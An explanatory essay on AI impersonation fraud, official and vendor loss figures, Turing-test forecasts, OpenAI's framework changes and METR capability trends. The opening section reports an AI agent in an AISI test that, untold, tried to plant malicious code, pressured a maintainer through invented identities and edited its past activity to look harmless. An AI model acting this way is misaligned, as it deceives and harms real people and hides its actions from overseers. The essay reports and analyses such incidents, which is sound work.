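In all these cases, a person decided to deceive somebody and used AI to do it. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report*, which describes a case where an AI agent decided to deceive somebody without being told to. An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps by itself.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents using seven models. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Most of the activity came from a single agent, and much of it did not involve impersonation.

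That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, after noticing unusual data leaving its systems, and shut down the runs within about an hour.

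The agent attempted the easiest kind of impersonation, inventing people instead of copying real ones, and it failed. However, without a human fraudster directing it, it used several false identities towards one goal and adjusted its story when challenged. Sustained impersonation requires both of these, among other skills. All the unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July, so it doesn't establish that an agent could keep this up for weeks.

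The conditions were also unusual. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution, and nobody had told it to avoid deceiving people. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. This uncertainty makes the incident weak evidence about how often agents would deceive people in ordinary use. It matters less for judging what agents can do, because the messages went to a real person either way. Most of what is known comes from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American. The software platform GitHub did confirm that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules.

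### What the official figures count

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first to include a section on AI. It attributes 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses to AI-related crime, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The table compares AI-related losses with total losses. For individual crimes, the totals come from IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, and the AI-related losses come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. "Business email compromise" means posing as an executive or supplier, usually by email, to get a company to send money.

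| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | almost $21 billion | $893 million | 4% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | more than $30 million | 1% |

About 70% of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud. Some of that involved impersonation, such as a fake video of a celebrity recommending a scheme, but scammers can also use AI to write a sales pitch without impersonating anyone. Calls that imitate the voice of a relative in trouble, which feature heavily in public warnings, accounted for just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI-related total, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*.

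The main weakness of these figures is that victims seldom know whether AI was involved. The counts may be too low because victims don't recognise a good clone, or too high because they mistake a convincing human impostor for a machine. The FBI says that its AI figures could be understated. It tied only $632 million of $8.6 billion in investment fraud to AI, but much of the rest may have involved no AI, so the gap doesn't support iTnews's suggestion that most victims can't recognise the technology. IC3's figure of $797.9 million for people posing as government officials also doesn't separate cloned voices from criminals using their own.

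If the $129 million alleged in the November indictment is right, one gang took about $77 million a year, more than twice the $30 million in business email compromise losses that the FBI attributes to AI for all of 2025. Some of the victims were outside the United States and might never have complained to the FBI, but this rough comparison still suggests that the FBI's figure leaves out a good deal of the losses.

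SecureWorld treats the $893 million as a minimum. That is plausible for fraud involving AI, but the harm AI caused may be smaller, because some of these frauds would have succeeded without it. A Czech police official told Lupa.cz about an earlier wave of fraud in which criminals called elderly people and claimed that a grandchild had been in an accident. The callers chose victims by looking for old-fashioned first names in the telephone directory. The wave ended around 2021, after police caught the gang and the online directory became harder to abuse. Fake relatives in the Czech Republic now usually send a text or WhatsApp message from a "new number", which doesn't require a voice clone either.

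Impersonation can also cause harm that financial losses don't measure. PPC Land's *ai linked fraud costs americans 893 million fbi reports for 2025* notes that the FBI found job candidates using altered voices or deepfake video in online interviews. The direct losses are small, but someone hired under a false identity may gain access to an employer's systems.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects consumer complaints separately, recorded $7.9 billion in losses to investment scams in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. That total includes scams with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the loss AI accounts for.

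### Vendors' claims

Companies that sell protection against deepfakes tend to give much larger numbers. Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* reports that identifAI, an Italian detection firm, cites a projection by the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI could drive American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. Losses would have to grow about 45-fold in two years to reach that from the FBI's $893 million for 2025. The projection may include fraud that is never reported to the FBI, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But $40 billion is nearly double the losses the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2025, and little in the official data supports the projection.

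Khaleej Times quotes another Deloitte figure, that deepfake content on social media grew by 550% between 2019 and 2023. This figure counts content, not victims, and the starting point was low. In identifAI's own data on whom deepfake fraud targets, 55.8% of cases fall under "Other / Unspecified", so its ranking of targets could look quite different if the firm knew who was targeted in those cases.

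Surveys are harder to dismiss, but they count more than financial losses. Gartner, a research firm, found that 41% of corporate security chiefs reported at least one incident in the past year involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call, and 36% reported one on video, according to Help Net Security. Failed attempts would count, and presumably so would calls that someone only suspected were fake. Khaleej Times also cites a 2024 survey by Medius, a payments software company, in which 43% of finance professionals admitted falling victim to a deepfake scam. If that many had lost company money on the scale of the known cases, the FBI's total would be far higher than $30 million, which equals only about eleven thefts the size of the smallest in the November indictment, $2.68 million from a Rhode Island bank. Either most of Medius's victims lost very little and reported nothing, or many respondents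 counted something milder than a theft as falling victim.

Impersonation attempts on ordinary families seem to be getting more ambitious. ETV Bharat's *Nashik Woman Targeted In Deepfake Video Call Scam* (2026) reports that in November 2026, a hospital worker in Nashik, India, received a video call that showed her daughter's face and asked for tuition fees in what sounded exactly like her daughter's voice. The daughter was at home for the holidays. When the mother questioned the caller, the call ended.

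### Defences and their limits

For most people, the best defence is probably to call the supposed speaker back on a number they already have, which works however good the clone is. The Singapore victim discovered the fraud by contacting the real official, and would have kept his money if he had done so before paying. The number has to come from a source other than the caller, though. In the frauds that prosecutors allege, the fake executive referred employees to a fake lawyer, who generally used a real lawyer's name. An employee who looked up the name would have found a real lawyer at a real firm, and might have taken that as independent confirmation.

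A callback from the finance department would not have stopped the Fideuram fraud, because the order to pay came from the bank's real chairman, who believed in the transaction and would have confirmed it. A check by someone with the authority to refuse might have worked better. In October 2024 an employee of a large New York investment bank approved a payment of about $2.85 million to the alleged gang, but the bank's back office stopped it, according to Biometric Update. Fideuram recovered more than half of its money because it acted quickly after the transfers. Such recoveries become much harder once thieves have turned the money into cryptocurrency.

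Families can ask the caller about something only the real person would know, as experts advised after the Nashik call. A recording can't answer, but a live impostor may be able to if the information is on social media. Looking for visual faults is less reliable. In Singapore, the police found several faults in footage that had convinced the victim. The Hong Kong police suggested asking people on a call to move, and security companies suggest looking for odd blinking or lighting, but such advice goes out of date as the technology improves.

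Detection software, like human listeners, struggles because fakes are rare. If one call in 1,000 is fake and the software wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, it raises about ten false alarms for every fake call. The software also has to run on the channel the fraudsters use. The Fideuram and Singapore frauds both began on WhatsApp, which a company's own security tools may not monitor.

Simple filters can catch careless impostors in text. Max Spero, who runs the AI-detection firm Pangram, said in a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz that one question on its job application form had cut the applications to review by 60%. The question in effect asked applicants to name a snack if they were human, and many answered with a machine learning concept. More than 200 wrote that they were not an AI and then gave nearly identical answers, most often trail mix or dark chocolate. The question catches mass-produced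 applications, but someone who reads the form before submitting it would get through.

Content provenance instead marks what is genuine. Under standards such as C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. This helps a newspaper check a photograph, but a missing record proves little because most genuine recordings have none and copying a file can remove the record. Ordinary phone calls don't carry one.

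The law mostly treats AI impersonation as a new way of committing existing crimes. The three men in the American case face charges of wire fraud, money laundering and aggravated identity theft, none of which depends on AI. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on automated calls with artificial voices also cover AI-generated ones. The FTC's Impersonation Rule lets it seek penalties from those who pose as a business or a government agency, but as adopted in 2024 it did not cover impersonation of private individuals, such as someone's daughter. The European Union's AI Act requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, a duty due to apply from August 2026. Disclosure rules can restrain advertisers and political campaigns, but fraudsters have no reason to obey them. Catching suspects who work across borders also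 takes time. American authorities had the three men arrested abroad between June and September 2026 and were still seeking to extradite them in November.

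## When impersonation became dangerous, and who predicted it

When AI impersonation became dangerous depends on the kind of impersonation and on what counts as danger. The table gives a date for each combination, based on the experiments and cases described above. "Cheap" means that someone without unusual skill or money can do it with free or commercially available tools.

"Reached" means a sound experiment or a well-established case supports the entry. "Disputed" means there is some evidence but serious doubt about what the AI did. "Not shown" means there seems to be no good public example. Each date marks the earliest good evidence, so the capability may be older.

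| Level | Technically possible | Cheap | Causing documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat with a stranger | Reached, March 2025 (2023 on an easier test) | Reached, March 2025 | Disputed, 2025 |
| Recorded voice of a named person | Reached, January 2024 (probably 2019) | Reached, January 2024 | Reached, May 2026 (probably 2019) |
| Live voice of a named person | Disputed, July 2024 | Disputed, November 2026 | Disputed, July 2024 |
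| Live video of a named person | Disputed, early 2024 | Disputed, November 2026 | Disputed, early 2024 |
| A relationship kept up for weeks | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| A campaign run without human help | Disputed, July 2026 | Not shown | Not shown |

Impersonating a human in text chat became cheap as soon as researchers demonstrated it, because the models that did well in Jones and Bergen's five-minute test were already openly available. Harm from impersonation is harder to establish, because the FBI's figure for AI-related investment fraud doesn't separate impersonation from other uses of AI.

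The fake Biden call is enough evidence to fill in the first two columns for recorded voices, because one political consultant was able to commission it, but its effect on the vote is unknown. The Singapore fraud is a better-established example of harm, because police examined the footage and found false audio. The 2019 theft from a British energy company is probably an earlier example, though the evidence that AI produced the voice is weaker.

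In live voice impersonation, either a person talks while software changes the voice, or the AI also decides what to say. The gang in the American indictment probably used the first method, if the allegations are true. *Human or Machine?* tested nine systems of the second kind. Listeners took them for human in only 7% to 31% of recorded dialogues, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation nearly as well as people do, but their rhythm was too regular and they left out hesitations and breaths. None of the systems was newer than 2025, so newer ones may already do better.

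Arup's loss is certain, but it is unclear whether the faces on the screen could respond live. The call in Nashik is the best hint that live video impersonation has become cheap, because a criminal would be unlikely to spend much to steal one student's tuition fees. However, the evidence for that call is a single news report.

The July 2026 incident at the AI Security Institute comes closest to a campaign without human help. The agent's invented identities lasted a few days at most and failed to persuade their only target.

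### Turing's forecast for 2000

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) made the earliest forecast precise enough to check. He predicted that by about 2000, a machine would fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions.

Turing's prediction had not come true by 2000. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). In 2014 the University of Reading announced that the program Eugene Goostman had fooled 33% of judges in five-minute conversations, The Daily Dot reported. In a large public game in 2023, players talking to a bot recognised it 60% of the time, but those chats lasted two minutes. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute test, interrogators were right in 27% of the games against GPT-4.5 with its persona. Turing's date was therefore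 too early by 14, 23 or 25 years, depending on which result one accepts.

His 30% mark was also low. Even ELIZA, the chatbot from the 1960s, nearly reached it with the Prolific participants in Jones and Bergen's test. Turing's standard for a thinking machine was whether interrogators would be wrong as often as they were when a man pretended to be a woman. As Wellyanto and colleagues point out, he did not offer the 70% figure as that standard.

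Turing's hardware estimate was less accurate. He thought a storage capacity of about a billion would be enough, which by his definition means a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. LLaMa-3.1, which won 56% of its games with the persona, has 405 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, they take up about 6,500 times as much space as Turing estimated. A much smaller model might achieve the same result, but probably not one of 125 megabytes.

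### The bet on 2029

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000. The rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), set a much harder test for the machine than Turing's forecast did.

Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate. The computer must convince at least two of them that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Each judge questions the computer for 24 times as long as an interrogator did in Jones and Bergen's test. The committee that picks the judges includes Kapor or someone he chooses, so the judges are unlikely to spend the two hours on small talk.

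The 2025 result leaves the bet open. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found Eugene Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. By September 2025, 524 people on the forecasting website Metaculus had put the chance of a pass under these rules before 2030 at 85% (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). On a separate question about a long test with informed, adversarial judges, the median forecast was April 2029.

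Kurzweil also expects increasingly realistic simulations of individuals, with their memories and personalities, towards the end of this decade, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. This had not clearly happened by 2026, since acquaintances in *Individual Turing Test* still preferred the person's real replies, but about three years remain for his prediction to come true.

### Warnings about misuse

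Forecasts of harm have been vaguer than forecasts about tests. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered roughly the next five years. They expected AI to make it cheap to tailor deceptive messages to each victim, and they warned of attackers using synthetic speech to impersonate people. They also thought chatbots might win a victim's trust over longer conversations, and perhaps eventually pose as someone else on a video call.

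The forecast has held up well as a list of methods. Criminals cloned an executive's voice the following year, and the Arup fraud came about a year after the forecast's five-year period ended. There is still no public record of a chatbot winning someone's trust over weeks without human direction. The researchers gave no probabilities, though, so hardly any outcome could have proved them wrong.

A year later, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of English, because it worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Documented harm from text impersonation is still in dispute seven years later, so the fear was premature for that model. But OpenAI was taking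 a precaution under uncertainty, which can be reasonable even if the harm never comes.

In a 2025 talk, Sam Altman warned of an "impending" fraud crisis, which Fox Business reported under the headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'*. Neither wording is precise about timing. Nine days after the talk, Talcove (2025) replied in *I’m a cybersecurity CEO who advises over 9,000 agencies* that the crisis was already here. As a cybersecurity executive, he has a commercial interest in that answer. Who was right depends on how large the losses must be to count as a crisis. AI-related crime made up about 4% of the internet crime losses reported to the FBI in 2025, which is hard to call a crisis. The individual thefts disclosed in 2026 were much larger, but there are no full-year figures yet.

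Altman worried that banks still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity. In the large frauds described above, criminals deceived employees and a bank chairman, and none is known to have depended on software accepting a cloned voice. He may well be right about voiceprints, but they don't explain the losses so far.

No forecast from 2026 seems to put both a date and a probability on harm from impersonation. Deloitte's projection of $40 billion in American losses by 2027 has a date but no probability, and the Metaculus questions are about tests rather than harm. A gradable forecast might give the probability that the FBI will attribute more than $2 billion of losses in 2026 to AI-related crime.

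### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe. Its Preparedness Framework sets rules for when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. In the first version, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The persuasion category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). The table gives the four risk levels and what OpenAI would allow itself to do with a model at each level after adding safeguards.

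| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human writing, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Release it |
| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Stop developing it |

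OpenAI placed help with typical scams and targeted phishing at the medium level, so even under the old rules it could have released a model that was very useful to ordinary fraudsters. By 2026 AI had gone beyond the medium description, because in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues it moved opinions further than elite debaters did. It's unclear whether that makes it a "country-wide change agent", because the phrase doesn't correspond to any obvious measurement.

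The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed persuasion. It covers only risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

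The definition excludes fraud because the losses are too small. All the internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost almost $21 billion, about a tenth of even $200 billion. Political manipulation is harder to dismiss this way, because its worst effects, such as a stolen election, aren't measured in deaths or dollars. The definition counts only deaths and dollars, so it leaves these effects out however serious they are.

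Fortune (2025) reported divided outside opinion. One critic called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a biological weapon. That is a fair objection to the old category, but it is weaker for social engineering, where testers can at least count how often people hand over a password.

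OpenAI still covers social engineering under "long-range autonomy", a research category for a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, including tricking people where necessary. This is close to the last row of the first table, but the category has no formal thresholds that can block a release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after its Astra model had come near the critical level for cyberattacks. It is not clear whether persuasion will return.

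### How the threshold moves the date

The date when a computer first successfully imitated a person in text depends on which test one accepts. It is 2014 by the Goostman result, 2023 by the two-minute game and 2025 by the five-minute test, while under the rules of Kurzweil's bet it has yet to happen. People may therefore agree about everything that happened and still give dates more than ten years apart.

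Voice cloning was possible years before it caused any large measured harm. Criminals had probably cloned a voice by 2019, yet the FBI attributed only a little over $5 million of losses in 2025 to calls imitating a relative in trouble. Incomplete counting may explain some of the delay, but criminals also have little reason to change methods while plain text messages still work.

Early 2024 is the most defensible single date for when impersonation became dangerous. Within a few weeks, thousands of voters received phone calls from a fake president, and a company lost $25.6 million because of a fake video meeting. By then people could do serious harm by deceiving others with AI, although total losses were small compared with other fraud and a human still ran each scheme.

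### Whether imitation means that superintelligence is near

Turing used imitation as a test because an interrogator can ask about almost anything, including poetry, arithmetic and chess. A machine that stood up to any line of questioning would need abilities about as broad as a person's. Kurzweil holds a strong version of this view. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him as expecting computers to pass the test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". If a pass indicates that, the 2025 result might mean human-level AI is already here and superintelligence could follow soon.

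Jones and Bergen's own results are strong evidence against this reading. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write software and ELIZA only matches patterns in what people type. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making it any more intelligent. So the scores can't be a close measure of intelligence. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems.

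They add, in the machine's favour, that a system can lose through superficial faults but can't win by superficial tricks alone, because in every game it has to seem more human than a real person. GPT-4.5 does seem to have had real conversational skill, but the interrogators seldom asked anything that would have required more.

A machine imitating a human also benefits from hiding what it can do. Interrogators were most often right when they identified the human by a lack of knowledge, and the successful persona included an instruction not to pretend to know much about the world. Turing anticipated that a machine could reveal itself by doing arithmetic too quickly and accurately. In his sample dialogue, the machine takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and then answers 105,621, which is 100 too low, though he may not have intended the mistake.

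The best possible result in a Turing test is to be taken for an ordinary person, so no score can distinguish human-level AI from something far beyond it. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means that interrogators had a mistaken idea of how people write, not that the model was more than human. Failing the test is also weak evidence about a system's abilities. The speech systems, for example, followed the conversation well but were recognized as machines by their delivery.

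A pass under the rules of Kurzweil's bet would be better evidence, because in two hours a judge could teach the candidate an unfamiliar game or return to an earlier answer to look for contradictions. It would still be evidence only of roughly human breadth, and getting from there to superintelligence would need a separate argument. According to Mediafax, even Kurzweil still dates human-level AI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045, 16 years later.

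Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and thinks a machine was 1.1 times as likely to pass the five-minute test by 2025 if superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2028 as if it won't. The pass should raise her estimate to just under 22%. If her ratio for a two-hour pass were 1.5, that pass would raise her estimate from 20% to about 27%. Both ratios are illustrations, but a much larger one would be hard to justify for the five-minute test, because a machine could easily have passed it in 2025 even if superintelligence were still decades away.

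## Benchmark trends and what extrapolating them implies

People who expect superintelligence soon usually cite benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, rather than how well AI imitates humans. A single benchmark rarely gives a long trend, because models soon solve nearly all of it and researchers have to switch to a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by rating tasks by how long they take people. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score.

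### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. To measure task length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then runs the model six times on each task and checks whether it exploited a flaw in the scoring in any run.

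Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

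A model's time horizon can vary greatly with the success rate required. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours but an 80% horizon of only one hour. Extending a curve through those two points would put the 99% horizon at roughly eight seconds. That figure isn't reliable, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks.

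AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 14-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 14 hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every 14-hour task. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

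### The series so far

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks. The first four rows of the table come from that work. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so those values may have changed somewhat since.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
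| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Part of this apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. With the older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

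The measurements became less certain as the models improved. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which was 30 hours according to Todd, and METR had timed people on just five of the 31. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to limit the estimate from above. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval around METR's estimate of 12 hours therefore runs from 5 to 66 hours. Todd's figure of 14 hours is well within that range. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

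In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

On 20 November, METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks presumably reduce the problem at 16 hours, but METR has only estimated how long they take people, so any error in those estimates would carry over into the horizon.

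### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks into a single score per model. On Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 10 points a year up to GPT-5 and 16 since. Epoch dates the start of the faster trend to early 2024, before any of the models that now do much AI research existed.

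In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 16 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This agrees with METR's recent figures but isn't independent confirmation of them, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

Anthropic's scores have risen unusually quickly, though Naam notes that much of the rise was catching up with competitors. Todd wrote in spring 2026 that Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, but matched the trend on Epoch's. A reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, one of them converted to Epoch's scale, so they can't be used to check each other.

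Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models show no clear further acceleration after Mythos, but that the trend looks different when unreleased internal models are included. This difference is the main evidence for the speed-up at Anthropic in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The index shows which model is ahead and how fast the best score is rising. But no score on it marks the arrival of superintelligence, so extending the trend can only estimate when models will reach a given score.

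### Extending the line to a working year

Time horizons are easier to extrapolate because hours are a meaningful unit. A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, so going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-year horizon would take a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. The table shows when a model would reach that horizon under different assumptions.

| Starting point | Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
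|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 89 days | November 2027 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 4 months | July 2028 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 7 months | April 2030 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | May 2028 |

The last row uses the November measurement of about a working week, dated from September because GPT-6 Astra was already OpenAI's current model by then.

Three of the four dates fall before the end of 2028, but they are less certain than they look. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the uncertainty about the starting point alone spans about 15 months. The dates also depend on the success rate required. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours, which is nine doublings short of 2,000 hours. At the same pace, those doublings would take until March 2029.

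The trend may also change. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It saw no sign of a slowdown, but that isn't strong evidence that one won't come, because an S-shaped curve also looks exponential in its early stages. METR notes that small differences in the early data can produce wildly different estimates of where such a curve levels off.

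Growth could instead get faster. Todd reports a common argument that once AI learns the planning and error-correction needed for a project lasting weeks, it should be able to manage one lasting months. A reader objected that people don't work this way, since a junior developer who can deliver a multi-week feature isn't ready to lead a large multi-year project. Both arguments are plausible, and the measurements so far don't settle which is right. Models such as the AI Futures Model are built to estimate whether AI research done by AI would steepen the trend.

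### Why a working-year horizon would not show superintelligence

METR's scale compares AI with competent professionals who are new to a project. A 2,000-hour horizon would mean that a model could succeed half the time at tasks that take such a person a working year. That may not require superintelligence, which means far exceeding the best people, because a long task may need only the skills of an ordinary engineer.

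METR's tasks also come mainly from three technical fields. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model with a horizon of a working year in software might have a horizon of only a few days in another field, and so fall well short of superintelligence. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a similar objection in 2025, when people took METR's original graph to mean that AGI would arrive within five years.

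The tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that none involves cooperating or competing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also argues that METR timed too few people from too narrow a group, and concludes that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion goes too far, because a badly calibrated scale would distort the length of every horizon but wouldn't easily turn a flat trend into one in which newer models keep completing harder tasks. His criticism is much stronger against reading "12 hours" as 12 hours of somebody's job, which METR itself warns against.

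METR's November tests suggest that models do worse when tasks are less tidy. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. These tasks resemble a research leader's daily work of deciding what is worth measuring and which arguments are good.

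A model with a working-year horizon would still matter. A company could run thousands of copies of it, each faster than a person, and discard failed attempts. That might well come close to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, and would make the further step to superintelligence a much more urgent question.

### The argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who covers AI, offers a different reason to think AI research will soon be automated. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could come as early as 2027. That is closer to TED-AI than to superintelligence under the definitions used here.

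Patel's main reason is how fast AI has improved at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they began solving problems that had been open for decades. He thinks AI research rewards the same strengths as mathematics, which are enormous persistence and the ability to combine ideas from neighbouring fields.

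He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them already knew the value of attention, one of its main techniques. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, argues that somebody could have combined its components two years earlier. If so, a system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found the design sooner.

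The argument depends partly on whether the most impressive mathematical results are real. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that it can. It comes with a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

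The Clay Institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two in which the flow breaks down, statements C and D, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* These versions allow a smooth outside force, and OpenAI's example uses one. The result would answer the official problem but leave open whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof, but added "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". Two days after the announcement, nobody had independently verified it, according to IBTimes' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The Clay Institute's lack of acceptance is not evidence against the proof, because the institute considers a prize only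 after a proof has appeared in a suitable publication, won general acceptance and stood for at least two years. It therefore cannot award the prize before autumn 2028.

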